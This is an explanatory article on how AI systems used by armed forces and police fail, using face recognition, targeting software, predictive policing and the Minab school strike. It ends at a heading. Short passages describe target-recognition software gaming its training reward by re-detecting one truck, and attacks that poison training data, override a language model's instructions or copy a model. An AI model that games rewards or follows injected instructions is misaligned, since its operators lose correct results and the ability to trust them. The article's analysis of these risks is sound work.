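# Types of risk from AI systems used by armed forces and police

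## What do armed forces and police use AI for, and how can it go wrong?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks people would otherwise do by looking, judging or writing. Armed forces, police, border guards and intelligence services use it to find vehicles in satellite images, match faces against lists of wanted people, rank places and people by how dangerous they seem, draft reports and steer drones. Most of these systems only give people information, but a few weapons select a target and strike it without anyone deciding in between. Possible harms range from arresting an innocent person to attacking the wrong building.

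Armed forces and police belong to the security sector. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the democratic control of armed forces and police, published the primer *The Security Sector* in 2022. It defines the sector's core as the bodies that a state authorises to use force: armed forces, police, intelligence services, border guards and customs. Using force includes threatening it and limiting basic rights where the law allows, so a border guard who detains a traveller is using force. Broader definitions of the sector add courts, parliaments and private security companies. Here, a security sector actor is any body that may use or threaten force for the state.

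One practical reason to treat soldiers and police together is that their work overlaps in some states. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, that some states give their armed forces policing and border work, while others limit them to the battlefield.

An AI error is more serious in this sector than the same error elsewhere because police or soldiers may arrest or kill someone as a result. Police in Oklahoma arrested Kimberlee Williams in 2021 after a face search wrongly linked her to bank fraud in Maryland, a state that her lawyers say she had never visited. She spent six months in jail before the charges were dropped, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. Errors that kill people can't be corrected even this late. On 28 February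 2026, a strike on a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI* reports that later investigations raised the question of whether outdated intelligence and failures in the targeting process contributed. It remains unclear how much AI had to do with the strike.

Secrecy and missing records can make such errors harder to find. DCAF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Defence Sector* notes that military systems often run on classified information. Britain's police inspectorate found in November 2026 that police forces do not record how they use searches of stored face images. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, concluded that a person can therefore become a suspect with no record of why.

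### Five kinds of system

Recognition systems look for known kinds of things in images or video. Maven, which the US Department of Defense began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in them and directs analysts to unusual activity. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the US Congress's audit agency, describes it as a flagship among the department's 378 reported uses of AI. Police apply the same technique to faces. Live recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist. One English force, Hampshire and Isle of Wight, scanned 406,001 faces in 20 deployments over a year and recorded 26 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Retrospective recognition compares a picture from a crime scene with stored photographs to identify the person. A live search starts with people police already want, but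 a wrong match in a retrospective search can produce a suspect who has no other link to the crime.

Scoring and forecasting systems assign a number to a person, a place or a machine. Lavender, an Israeli system, marked 37,000 people in Gaza as potential targets, according to a Guardian report cited by NDTV. A milder military use is predicting which vehicle part will fail next; the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists maintenance among the jobs for which US forces have adopted AI. Police forecasting software typically uses records of past crimes to rank neighbourhoods by expected crime. ISSAT's *Artificial Intelligence and SSG/R* (2023), a note from advisers on security sector reform, lists forecasting as one of four main uses of AI in security and justice institutions. The numbers are often guesses about things nobody can observe directly, such as membership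 of an armed group or next week's burglaries, even though they look like measurements.

A decision-support system gives people information, scores or recommendations to help them make decisions, and the largest ones merge many sources. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps in one place. US officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, or about one every three minutes (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). More than 100,000 personnel now use the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It assigns confidence scores to possible targets, suggests weapons and ranks courses of action, and a person gives the final order. The police counterpart is the real-time crime centre, where staff bring together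 emergency calls, cameras and drone video. In Dallas, people still do much of the merging. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program* describes pilots who read incoming calls and dispatchers' notes, decide whether to launch a drone, and radio what they see to the officers on their way.

Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, and often images, that answer questions and carry out instructions. NDTV describes one of them, Anthropic's Claude, as central to the Maven Smart System. DCAF lists automatic report generation among the uses of AI by police and intelligence services. A language model returns sentences that a reader has to check one by one, whereas a recogniser returns a label and a score.

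An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects a target and applies force to it without further human intervention. Russia's V2U drone appears to be one. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reports that Ukrainian analysts found a small computer for AI software in recovered V2Us, and that examples from late 2025 no longer carried the radio equipment an operator would need to steer them. A military analyst explains in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that such a drone broadly works by comparing what its camera sees with stored examples, then adjusting its engine and control surfaces to fly at a match. In other weapons, software makes only part of the targeting decision. In July 2026, Russian operators chose a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as the target area, software on board the drone chose the exact point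 of impact, and three civilians died.

Police machines of this kind mostly carry cameras. Fernández's *Called 911?* describes New York police drones that fly themselves to selected emergency calls and stream video to officers' phones. By February 2026, more than 1,000 American public safety agencies, including fire services, held waivers for automated drone flights, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026).

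### Training, testing and deployment

Nearly all of these systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from examples. Suppose an army wants software that marks tanks in drone video. Staff collect many thousands of images and label each one "tank" or "no tank" to create the training data. The model is a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, which at first gives each image a random score. A training program feeds in an image, compares the model's score with the label, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, images of tanks get high scores and other images get low ones. Because no engineer wrote down what a tank looks like, it is hard to say why a particular image scored high. Persi Paoli and colleagues discuss this problem as opacity.

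To test a model, developers hold back some of the labelled images, run the finished model on them and count its mistakes. This estimates only how well the model will do on similar images. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn against assuming that a system that passed in the desert will work equally well in snow. They also want evaluation to continue after delivery, since performance can change as new data come in.

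An army can know the software's error rate precisely in the laboratory, where test data is labelled with the correct answers, and still have only a rough idea of its error rate in use. When the software marks a shape as a tank in the field, somebody has to check by other means whether it was one, and in a war there may be nobody on the ground to look. Missed tanks are even harder to count, because the software doesn't log them.

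### False alarms, misses and the rarity of the thing sought

A detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong alarm, such as when the system matches an innocent person to a suspect or marks a civilian lorry as military. A false negative is a miss, such as when it fails to recognise a wanted person or leaves an enemy vehicle unmarked. People choose the threshold, the score above which the system reports a match, and this partly determines which error happens more often.

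A camera at a railway station might film 10,000 people in a day, 10 of them on a watchlist. These figures are invented.

| Threshold | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 55% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 17% |
| 0.70 | 9 | 1 | 300 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.70 finds three more wanted people but also stops 295 more innocent people. A better model would improve the results at every threshold, but someone would still have to choose one. The right choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A crew defending a ship against missiles may accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, but a police force that arrests someone on every alert should not.

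The last column surprises most people. At a threshold of 0.80 the camera wrongly flags only 40 of 9,990 innocent passers-by, or 0.4%, and yet five alerts in six are wrong. The cause is the base rate, meaning how common the thing sought is among all the people or objects examined. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of wanted people whom the system detects, and *f* for the share of innocent people whom it flags. Then

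share of alerts that are right = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

With *b* at 1 in 1,000, *d* at 80% and *f* at 0.4%, 17% of alerts are correct. With the same camera and settings, 67% would be correct if 1 passer-by in 100 were on the list, and 2% if 1 in 10,000 were.

Real systems at strict settings can do much better than the invented one. In a 2026 trial, police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and got 209 alerts, of which they counted eight as incorrect. They published an error rate of 0.0009%, which is eight divided by all the faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate is 3.8%, or about one in 26. The first rate describes the risk to a person who walks past the camera, while an officer responding to an alert needs the second. Neither rate shows how many wanted people the system missed.

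A high face-matching score means that the system rates two faces as alike under one method, which doesn't establish that they belong to the same person. According to Big Brother Watch's summary, the inspectorate in Britain found that some officers had treated such scores as entirely accurate and made no further enquiries.

### What the law requires

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, is the standard for judging mistakes in war. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects, not on civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to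 call off the attack if the target proves to be civilian or the harm excessive.

A false positive in target recognition is a problem of distinction, the requirement to tell lawful targets from civilians. Proportionality also requires an estimate of who else is nearby, which can be wrong even when the target is right. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest AI could help by combining blast radius, population density and time of day to advise a commander. Evidence from the field is limited and so far discouraging. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with AI-aided targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that they reduced civilian harm, though one campaign with early tools cannot show whether later tools reduce it.

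Police must follow domestic law and human rights law. An officer needs lawful grounds, such as reasonable suspicion, to stop or arrest someone. Any force or intrusion must be necessary for a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires, and officers may not discriminate, for instance by race or sex. The same standards apply to soldiers who do police work outside an armed conflict. Western Australia applies the requirement for lawful grounds to face recognition, ruling that an alert from a live system is not enough on its own to justify an arrest.

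Police can use facial recognition lawfully and still misidentify people. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras in London matched Shaun Thompson to a watchlist picture of his brother, and officers stopped him and threatened him with arrest. Thompson and a campaigner challenged the force's policy in court. The High Court dismissed the case in April 2026, holding that the policy, by then revised, put sufficient legal limits on the technology.

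### Risk, attack and misuse

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, so a frequent small harm and a rare grave one can deserve equal attention. It also depends on scale. If one in 100 of the 2,000 targets in Iran had been a mistake (an invented rate), there would have been twenty wrong strikes in four days. The same rate among police alerts might mean a few awkward conversations, provided that officers check before they act. The severity of the harm depends on that check. Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, spent nearly ten hours in detention in January 2026 after a retrospective search wrongly tied him to a burglary, although the police force that had sought him said its officers had first made their own visual comparison.

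People can also cause harm deliberately. An enemy or a criminal may attack the system. DCAF describes attacks that manipulate inputs to cause misclassification, corrupt training data, or give a language model instructions that override its intended behaviour. The system's owner may also misuse it. ISSAT warns that without checks and balances AI can serve political oppression and persecution, in which case a more accurate system does more damage.

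Failure and misuse are not always easy to tell apart. The British inspectorate found that police still use a face-search algorithm they know is more likely to misidentify people from ethnic minorities. The main subject here is unintended failure, including known faults that the owner has not fixed. Such failures have four main sources: poor data, biased outputs, brittleness in new conditions and a lack of meaningful human control.

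## How can the risks be classified?

These four sources are one way to classify the risks, and there is no standard scheme. Other schemes sort risks by what they damage, when they arise or the setting in which the system is used. The choice depends mostly on the scheme's purpose, so a diplomat trying to prevent a war needs different categories from an engineer trying to fix a camera.

### What published schemes sort on

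*AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023), written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, sorts the risks into two clusters. Risks of the technology are unintended failures, deliberate attacks on a system, and problems in how people work with it, such as trusting it too much. Risks to global security are miscalculation, where leaders misjudge a situation; escalation, where a conflict grows; and proliferation, where weapons spread to more hands. Half the scheme is about relations between states because the project was meant to prepare confidence-building measures, such as exchanges of information, that reduce states' mistrust of one another.

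A risk in one cluster often leads to a risk in the other. Puscas imagines a surveillance drone flying close to a contested border. Its navigation software was trained on the drone's own footage and on simulated flights. Over a cluttered landscape of mountains, lakes and villages, the vision system fails and the drone strays into the neighbouring country's airspace at a tense moment. That country may take this for a provocation or an attack and shoot. The accident is a safety failure in one cluster and an escalation in the other, and Puscas accepts that the boundaries between categories are not always clear.

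In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, classified the risks by their effects. Puscas summarises its categories as ethical and legal risks, operational risks and strategic risks, all from the perspective of the United States. These categories are useful to a minister deciding whether to accept a system, but less useful to whoever has to repair it. Suppose software marks an ambulance as a missile launcher and a crew fires. The strike may break the law, waste a missile that the unit needed and draw another state into the war. These effects all come from one mistake, but engineers cannot tell from them whether to change the training images, the screen or the rules for firing.

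*Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a guide for British policymakers, classifies risks by the stage at which they arise: design, training and testing; immediate deployment and use; and longer-term deployment, as a technology spreads through society. It recommends that governments deal with each risk as close to its source as possible, and knowing the stage helps identify who can act. However, one fault can affect several stages. For example, developers might train a camera system without winter pictures, a design error that causes false alarms once the system is in use. The guide covers every sector and leaves the particular risks of lethal autonomous weapons to further guidance.

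A commission that the Dutch government launched in 2023, the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, sorted by setting. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) treats peace and security, armed conflict, and effects beyond armed conflict separately, partly because different law applies. The United Nations Charter governs whether a state may use force at all, while humanitarian law governs how it fights. The commission also lists six common limitations of machine learning, which come closer to the four types used here:

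- false but plausible outputs
- unpredictable outputs
- bias
- brittleness together with poor data
- opacity
- vulnerability to outside interference

DCAF lists bias and discrimination, cybersecurity, disinformation and privacy as risks in the defence sector. It then describes how AI could weaken each of the principles of good governance, such as accountability and the rule of law. This suits a parliamentary committee, which has to ask about these principles. But brittleness has no heading of its own, and DCAF mentions a lack of human oversight only as one of several threats to the rule of law.

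None of these schemes is mainly about policing, although DCAF counts police among the actors in the defence sector. A category like proliferation is of little use to a police chief, who needs one that covers wrongful arrest. The four types classify risks by how the software, or people's use of it, can go wrong, because soldiers and police have these problems in common.

### Four types and a question for each

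Each type has a question that an investigator can ask about a system or an incident.

| Type | Sorting question | What the type describes |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Would correct, current and representative data have prevented the error? | A cause |
| Biased outputs | Do errors fall more heavily on some people for reasons irrelevant to the task? | A pattern of outcomes |
| Brittleness | Does performance fall sharply when conditions change? | A property of the system |
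| Lack of meaningful human control | Could a responsible person have understood and stopped the action in time? | A property of the arrangement between the system and people |

For the question about human control, "no" is the bad answer. For the others it is "yes".

The question about data covers both the examples a system learned from and the records it consults in use. To answer it, an investigator has to consider how the same system would have behaved with better data. This is sometimes easy to test when the fault is in a record, because the investigator can correct it, run the software again and see whether the alert disappears. Testing for a fault in the training data requires retraining the model, which is much more expensive, so in practice the answer may be an educated guess.

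A single incident can't establish that a system produces biased outputs, because a camera that wrongly matches a woman from a minority to a suspect might have made the same mistake with anyone. Investigators need many cases so that they can compare the share of innocent people the system flagged in each group. GC REAIM explains that these shares might differ because machine-learning models pick up correlations, not causes, so an imbalance in the training data can reappear in the results. Investigators also have to decide which reasons for flagging someone are relevant to the task, and people will disagree about this. For example, software that scores men of fighting age above elderly women is using age and sex, which have some connection to membership of an armed group, but many such men are civilians.

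Testing for brittleness requires measuring a system's performance in both familiar and changed conditions, because a system is brittle only if it does well in the first and badly in the second. Puscas gives the example of software that has learned to recognise ships from thousands of varied images but may still miss one when the weather changes. Puscas points out that such a system need not be weak by design. It may work very well within certain bounds, which makes it easy to trust too much.

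The question about human control has several parts, and a failure on any one of them is enough to place a risk in this category. For example, an operator may have a stop button but see only a score, which doesn't show what the system is about to do. An analyst may get the full file an hour after the strike, when it is too late to intervene. GC REAIM lists opacity as a separate limitation, but it belongs here insofar as it keeps people from judging an output. Puscas notes that the way people and machines work together can lead to accidents even when the system performs as its makers intended.

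The four types of risk differ in kind, and several can apply to the same system. An AI system can have a defective component, be safe only in certain conditions and have no overseer with the power to shut it down. Classifying each accident under only one type therefore loses information.

Poor data and brittleness are the hardest pair of risks to tell apart. GC REAIM puts them in one row of its list, with some reason, since a system that has seen too little variety will often fail when conditions change. But either can occur without the other. A wrong address in a register sends police to the wrong door even when conditions haven't changed. An army may have excellent pictures of the enemy's vehicles, but its software can still fail to recognize them once the enemy repaints them. The question about data is awkward to answer in this second case, because current pictures would have prevented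 the error but nobody could have taken them before the vehicles changed. Telling the army to collect better data is therefore poor advice. It needs to notice that performance has dropped and stop relying on the software until it has new pictures.

### One incident, several labels

In this invented example, border police in a mountain region use software to watch thermal cameras. The software estimates how likely each group of walkers is to be smugglers, and alerts a duty officer when the score passes 0.80. Its developers trained it on two summers of footage. One night in January, it gives a score of 0.91 to four shepherds, who belong to a minority with villages on both sides of the border. The duty officer sees the score and a map reference but no picture, and has 20 seconds to object before the system sends a patrol. It is the 28th alert of the night, compared with about four on a summer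 night. The officer does not object. The patrol arrives expecting armed smugglers, and shoots and wounds one of the shepherds.

Investigators start with the data. The shepherds had a winter grazing permit from October, but the software was using the August copy of the permit register. When they run the same footage with the current register, the score drops to 0.35, so the answer to the question about data is yes.

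Next they look at a year of false alarms.

| | Innocent groups flagged in summer | Innocent groups flagged in winter | Share of the groups' walks that take place in winter | Innocent groups flagged over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 2% | 14% | 10 in 12 | 12% |
| Everyone else | 2% | 14% | 1 in 12 | 3% |

The system is brittle, because its false alarm rate is seven times as high in snow. Its outputs are also biased, since over the year an innocent group from the minority is four times as likely to get a visit from a patrol. Within each season, however, the false alarm rate is the same for everybody. The whole gap arises because the minority's shepherds do most of their walking in the snowy months, when false alarms are more common, and walking in snow is no sign of smuggling. Training the software on winter footage might therefore remove the bias without any adjustment for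 ethnicity. If the minority's false alarm rate had been higher within the same season, the investigators would have had to look for another cause, perhaps in how the developers labelled the footage.

The question about control is the easiest to answer. The answer is no, because nobody could have understood what was happening from only a number in 20 seconds. The officer would have seen that they were sheep if given a picture and two minutes.

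All four labels apply, but they can't be used to divide the blame. An up-to-date register would probably have prevented the shooting, and winter footage or a picture on the screen might have too, so it makes no sense to assign a quarter of the fault to each type. Anyone who counts incidents by type should expect the percentages to add up to more than 100. The labels do help to identify who can fix each problem. Somebody failed to update the register, the developers left out winter footage, and a commander agreed to the 20 seconds. Bias is different because it is a pattern of outcomes, and nobody can fix it without finding what produces it.

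The faults also interacted. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, borrow some terms for this from research on climate risk. Factors aggregate when they are independent but add to the same risk, as the old register and the snow did here. They cascade when one sets off the next, as when the snow caused more alerts, which left the officer with less attention for each. An assessor who studies the four types one at a time, on a day with few alerts, could miss the cascade.

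### Is "military AI" one thing?

Some researchers doubt that any list of risks can fit "military AI", because the term covers too many different things. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that armed forces use or may soon use, including weapons, drone swarms, wargames, aerial refuelling, email and software that recommends targets. It argues that a criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. Worries about uncrewed aerial refuelling are mostly about whether it is technically feasible, with some concern for civilian aircraft and people on the ground. GAMECHANGER, a tool based on a language model, searches the US Department of Defense's policy documents. Wood and colleagues think it meets a real need and raises few concerns, because its users mainly ask it to find texts, not write them. A system that recommends targets raises different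 fears, including that more civilians will be harmed.

They conclude that people should avoid the word "AI" in these debates as far as possible and name the kind of system they mean. Otherwise, they warn, governments may end up with unworkable or foolish rules.

As a point about sweeping claims, this seems right. "Military AI is unreliable" is not something anyone could test. But a set of questions doesn't presuppose that every system will give the same answers. Take three of the systems already mentioned:

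- **Refuelling aircraft.** The question about bias hardly applies, since the software doesn't sort people. Brittleness matters a great deal, because air can be calm or turbulent.
- **GAMECHANGER.** The main worry is a document that is missing or out of date. Control is fairly easy, since the reader can open the policy and check it.
- **Lavender**, the Israeli system that scored people in Gaza as potential targets. All four questions are serious ones.

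Wood and colleagues discuss risks one system at a time, and some concerns recur. For example, they raise unpredictable behaviour for both wargame software and swarms. A common list of risks across systems makes this overlap easier to notice.

A scheme can also cover just one class of system. Blanchard and colleagues divide the risk from autonomous weapons into four parts. The hazard is whatever could do harm, including the weapon's autonomy, range and payload. Cluster munitions, for example, make a weapon more dangerous than munitions with a smaller blast. Exposure covers who and what is within the weapon's reach. Vulnerability covers what makes them easier to hurt, such as a disability or the lack of means to leave. Response covers measures that reduce the risk, such as a limit on where the weapon may operate or a remote off switch. Under this scheme, a very unpredictable weapon might be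 acceptable if it could do almost no damage.

For weapons, this is more informative than the four types, which deal mainly with how things go wrong and hardly at all with who is nearby. But it doesn't help much in comparing a weapon with a police face search.

The objection does limit how the four questions can be used. Answers for one system don't carry over to another, or even to the next version of the same one. An assessor would also have to ask the questions about each part of a large system, and then about the whole, because such systems contain several kinds of software. In one like the Maven Smart System, an object recogniser could be brittle in fog while a language model that summarises reports is unaffected by the weather. Wood and colleagues, who leave context out to keep their survey short, say that whether a use is permissible rarely depends on the system alone. An assessor should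 therefore classify each use of a system separately, such as a face search to identify a dead soldier and the same search at a demonstration.

Assessing hundreds of systems one at a time is slow, so GC REAIM ranks military activities to help decide where to begin. It rates each activity by how far it differs from civilian uses of AI, how much it depends on systems whose failure can kill, how central machine learning is to it, and how easily an error can spread to other activities. Command and communications, intelligence, weapons, and cyber operations rank highest, and personnel work ranks near the bottom. Military medicine rates high for the danger of failure but gets a lower priority because it overlaps heavily with civilian practice. The ranking therefore reflects where armed forces need rules of their own, which is not quite the same as where people are most likely to die.

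### What the four types leave out

The least obvious omission from these types is ordinary error. Even if the invented station camera had good data, its mistakes fell evenly across groups, conditions matched those of the test and an officer checked every alert, it would still flag 40 innocent people a day at a threshold of 0.80. The types can explain why a system does worse in use than in testing, or why nobody catches its mistakes, but not why it made mistakes in testing. The remedy for those mistakes is a better model, a different threshold or not using the system.

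A system can also learn the wrong task. Puscas imagines target-recognition software that earns a reward in training for each military truck it detects in an area. It learns to circle a small patch and detect the same truck repeatedly. The problem arises because the developers rewarded detections when they wanted different trucks found, so better pictures or calmer weather would not fix it. An alert operator might catch the problem, but it does not fit naturally into any of the other three types.

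Deliberate attacks can produce the same symptoms as the four types. For example, when someone plants false examples in the training data, the result looks like poor data. Wood and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 poisoned examples compromised a model. Other attacks have no counterpart among accidents. Puscas describes one in which the attacker records a system's answers to many inputs and uses them to build a close copy, which helps the attacker work out how to manipulate the original. Unlike accidents, attacks also adapt, because an enemy who finds a weakness will come back to it. An error rate from peacetime testing is therefore a poor guide to how a system will perform under attack.

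Escalation can occur even when every system works correctly. If two hostile states both use accurate software to speed up their decisions, each has less time to find out what the other intends. According to GC REAIM, earlier warning could give leaders more time to think, but faster operations could make a nuclear power fear losing its arsenal in a sudden strike, and so tempt it to strike first. Investigators who look at one system or one incident at a time are unlikely to see this risk, because it arises from how the two sides react to each other.

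Privacy is missing for a similar reason. DCAF warns of surveillance tools that collect and analyse large amounts of personal data without adequate safeguards. The harm doesn't depend on a mistake, since a camera that recognises everyone correctly intrudes on more people than one that often fails.

The most serious risk that the four questions omit is deliberate repression. Suppose a government uses face recognition to find everyone who attended a peaceful protest. The photographs are recent, the error rate is the same for every group, the system works in rain and at night, and a senior officer reviews each match and signs each arrest order. The system would pass on all four questions, but its purpose is wrong, and the people who could change that are judges, legislators and voters, not engineers.

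## What happens when the data are wrong, missing or out of date?

Poor data, the first of the four types, covers five main faults in military and police systems, and each needs a different repair.

### Five faults

Developers often train a system on whatever examples they can get, which may be unrepresentative. Training reduces the average error over all the examples, so rare kinds of case have little influence on the finished model. Suppose an army has 10,000 labelled pictures, 9,900 of them from desert and 100 from forest. A model that gets every desert picture right and half the forest pictures wrong makes 50 mistakes and scores 99.5%. If the test pictures come from the same collection, the test will give about the same figure, and nobody will notice that the model gets half the forest pictures wrong. Collections of faces can also be unbalanced, which is one reason face recognition makes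 more mistakes about some groups.

Armed forces keep lists of hospitals, schools and other places that they must not attack, but these lists can be incomplete. If nobody has added a new clinic to the list, software that checks only the list will treat the clinic like any other building.

Labels can be wrong because the people who assign them are tired, guessing or looking at a blurred picture. Scattered mistakes do less damage than consistent ones, because correct labels on similar pictures outweigh them. If annotators mark every lorry parked beside a missile launcher as military, the model learns to do the same. If the same people also labelled the test pictures, as is often the case, the test counts this error as correct.

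A proxy is a measurable feature that stands in for the thing one wants to know. Police records are a proxy for the amount of crime, since they include only the crimes that somebody reported or an officer came across. The records therefore reflect both how much crime there is and how hard police looked for it, and a model trained on them cannot separate the two.

Combat data are often scarce because armed forces can't collect footage of future wars or of enemy vehicles that haven't been built. Ukraine is an exception, at least for its own war. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of video from drone crews. Other armed forces fill the gap with synthetic data, such as images from a simulator. These are cheap to produce, and their labels are perfect because the programmer knows where each tank is. But a simulator contains only what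 its designers thought to put in. If simulated tanks have clean outlines and real ones are covered in mud, nets and branches, the model may learn to identify tanks by their clean outlines.

An out-of-date record was correct when somebody made it, and it looks no different from a current one. If one building in 50 changed its use each year (an invented rate), about 18% would have changed at least once after ten years. Dating each entry shows which ones need checking, but this helps only if somebody checks them.

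### How crime records feed on themselves

Police use of software to forecast where crime will happen, often called predictive policing, can create a feedback loop. Commanders send patrols to the areas the software ranks highest, officers record the crimes they find there, and the software uses those records to make the next ranking.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, simulated predictive policing in Oakland, California. They ran a published algorithm from PredPol, then a leading vendor, on the city's police records of drug crime. They also estimated drug use from a national health survey, which doesn't depend on where police patrol. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but the police records clustered in a few poorer, mostly non-white neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent patrols to those neighbourhoods, targeting Black people at about twice the rate of white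 people. Lum and Isaac then added 20% more recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent police, to imitate what extra patrols would find. The forecasts for those places rose further above those for the rest of the city.

In an invented example, two districts have equal crime, but one has 60 past crime records and the other has 40, perhaps because police used to patrol the first more heavily. Every day the software sends all the patrols to the district with more records, where officers record five crimes. After ten days the counts are 110 and 40, and the first district's share of the records has risen from 60% to 73%. Every new record describes a real crime, but the software receives no data to correct its error about the second district because no officers patrol there.

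The severity of the feedback loop depends on how police allocate patrols and count the crime they find. The two areas have equal crime in every row below, so the correct share of patrols for each is 50%.

| Rule | Records after ten days | First district's share | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patrols go where records are higher | 110 and 40 | 73% | Close to 100% |
| The same, but residents of each district also report five crimes a day | 160 and 90 | 64% | 67% |
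| Patrols are in proportion to records | 90 and 60 | 60% | 60% |
| Patrols are in proportion to records, and finds count for more where patrols are few | 110 and 90 | 55% | 50% |

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) proves why such loops occur. In its model, police choose which district to patrol by drawing a coloured ball from an urn. If they find a crime there, they put the ball back with another of the same colour, which makes them more likely to patrol that district again. When one district has even slightly more crime than the other, its colour eventually makes up nearly all the balls in the urn, and nearly every patrol goes there. Crime reports from residents weaken this effect but do not remove it.

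The proposed correction counts each find for less the more often the software sends police to that district. The last row of the table does this by dividing each district's finds by its share of the patrols. On the first day, officers find three crimes in the district with 60% of the patrols and two in the district with 40%. Dividing three by 0.6 and two by 0.4 gives five in both cases, correctly showing the districts as equal. The method needs at least a few patrols in every district, because a district without patrols has no records to reweight.

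Reweighting also assumes that police keep honest records. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019), in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, examined 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive systems while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. They call the records produced by such practices "dirty data", including planted evidence and manipulated crime figures. Reweighting cannot repair these records because it corrects for how often police look, not for what they write down. There is less evidence about actual harm. Richardson and colleagues found that Chicago had put such data directly into its system, but authorities in Maricopa County, Arizona, had disclosed too little to determine whether the same had happened there.

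The main objection is that Lum and Isaac chose an unusually bad case. Officers discover most drug crime themselves, whereas victims report most burglaries and car thefts, and PredPol said that it did not use its software to forecast drug crime. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial of the software in Los Angeles. Officers worked from the algorithm's map on some days and a human analyst's on others, and the ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol, though random assignment makes a slanted result harder to produce. The trial indicates that the algorithm was no worse than the analyst on this measure, but it can't show that either was fair, since both worked from police records. The feedback loop is probably a serious danger for drug and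 public-order offences, and a smaller one for crimes that victims usually report.

Several of the best-known American systems have since closed. In 2019, Chicago dropped a list that scored individuals. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing its budget, and Santa Cruz, the company's home city, banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica and shut down at the end of 2023. Shortly before that, Sankin and Mattu (2023), writing for The Markup, compared 23,631 of its forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with later crime reports and found that fewer than 100 matched. Part of the reason is that crime on a given block during a given shift is rare, so most such forecasts would fail even with good data.

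Police still use software to forecast crime. Amnesty International found in 2025 that 32 police forces in the United Kingdom had used it to predict where crime would happen. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned systems that rely solely on a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will offend, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places.

### The school in Minab

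Much of what the public knows about the strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Minab comes from anonymous officials. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on interviews with people involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails*, it was converted between 2013 and 2016. Builders fenced it off from the base, removed watchtowers and opened three public entrances. The school had blue and pink walls and a marked sports field, and it had been online for years.

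In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged a note about them. The analyst's tool was not linked to the main database the armed forces use to develop targets, so the note never reached the people who needed it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database as a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. People reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

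The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the database, therefore still listed the school as part of the base in February 2026. Officers at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used that entry to prepare the coordinates.

*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), in The New Arab, says three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officers bypassed them for "expediency". CNN's report, on the website of the broadcaster KEYT, describes a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Analysts had begun to update the records but hadn't finished. They updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed ones for later, according to Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.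 That order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which can move overnight, but is less sensible for buildings, because their use can change even though their location doesn't.

The missiles hit during lessons on the morning of 28 February, the first day of the war. The Los Angeles Times reports two Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Just Security reports three.

### What is known about the strike

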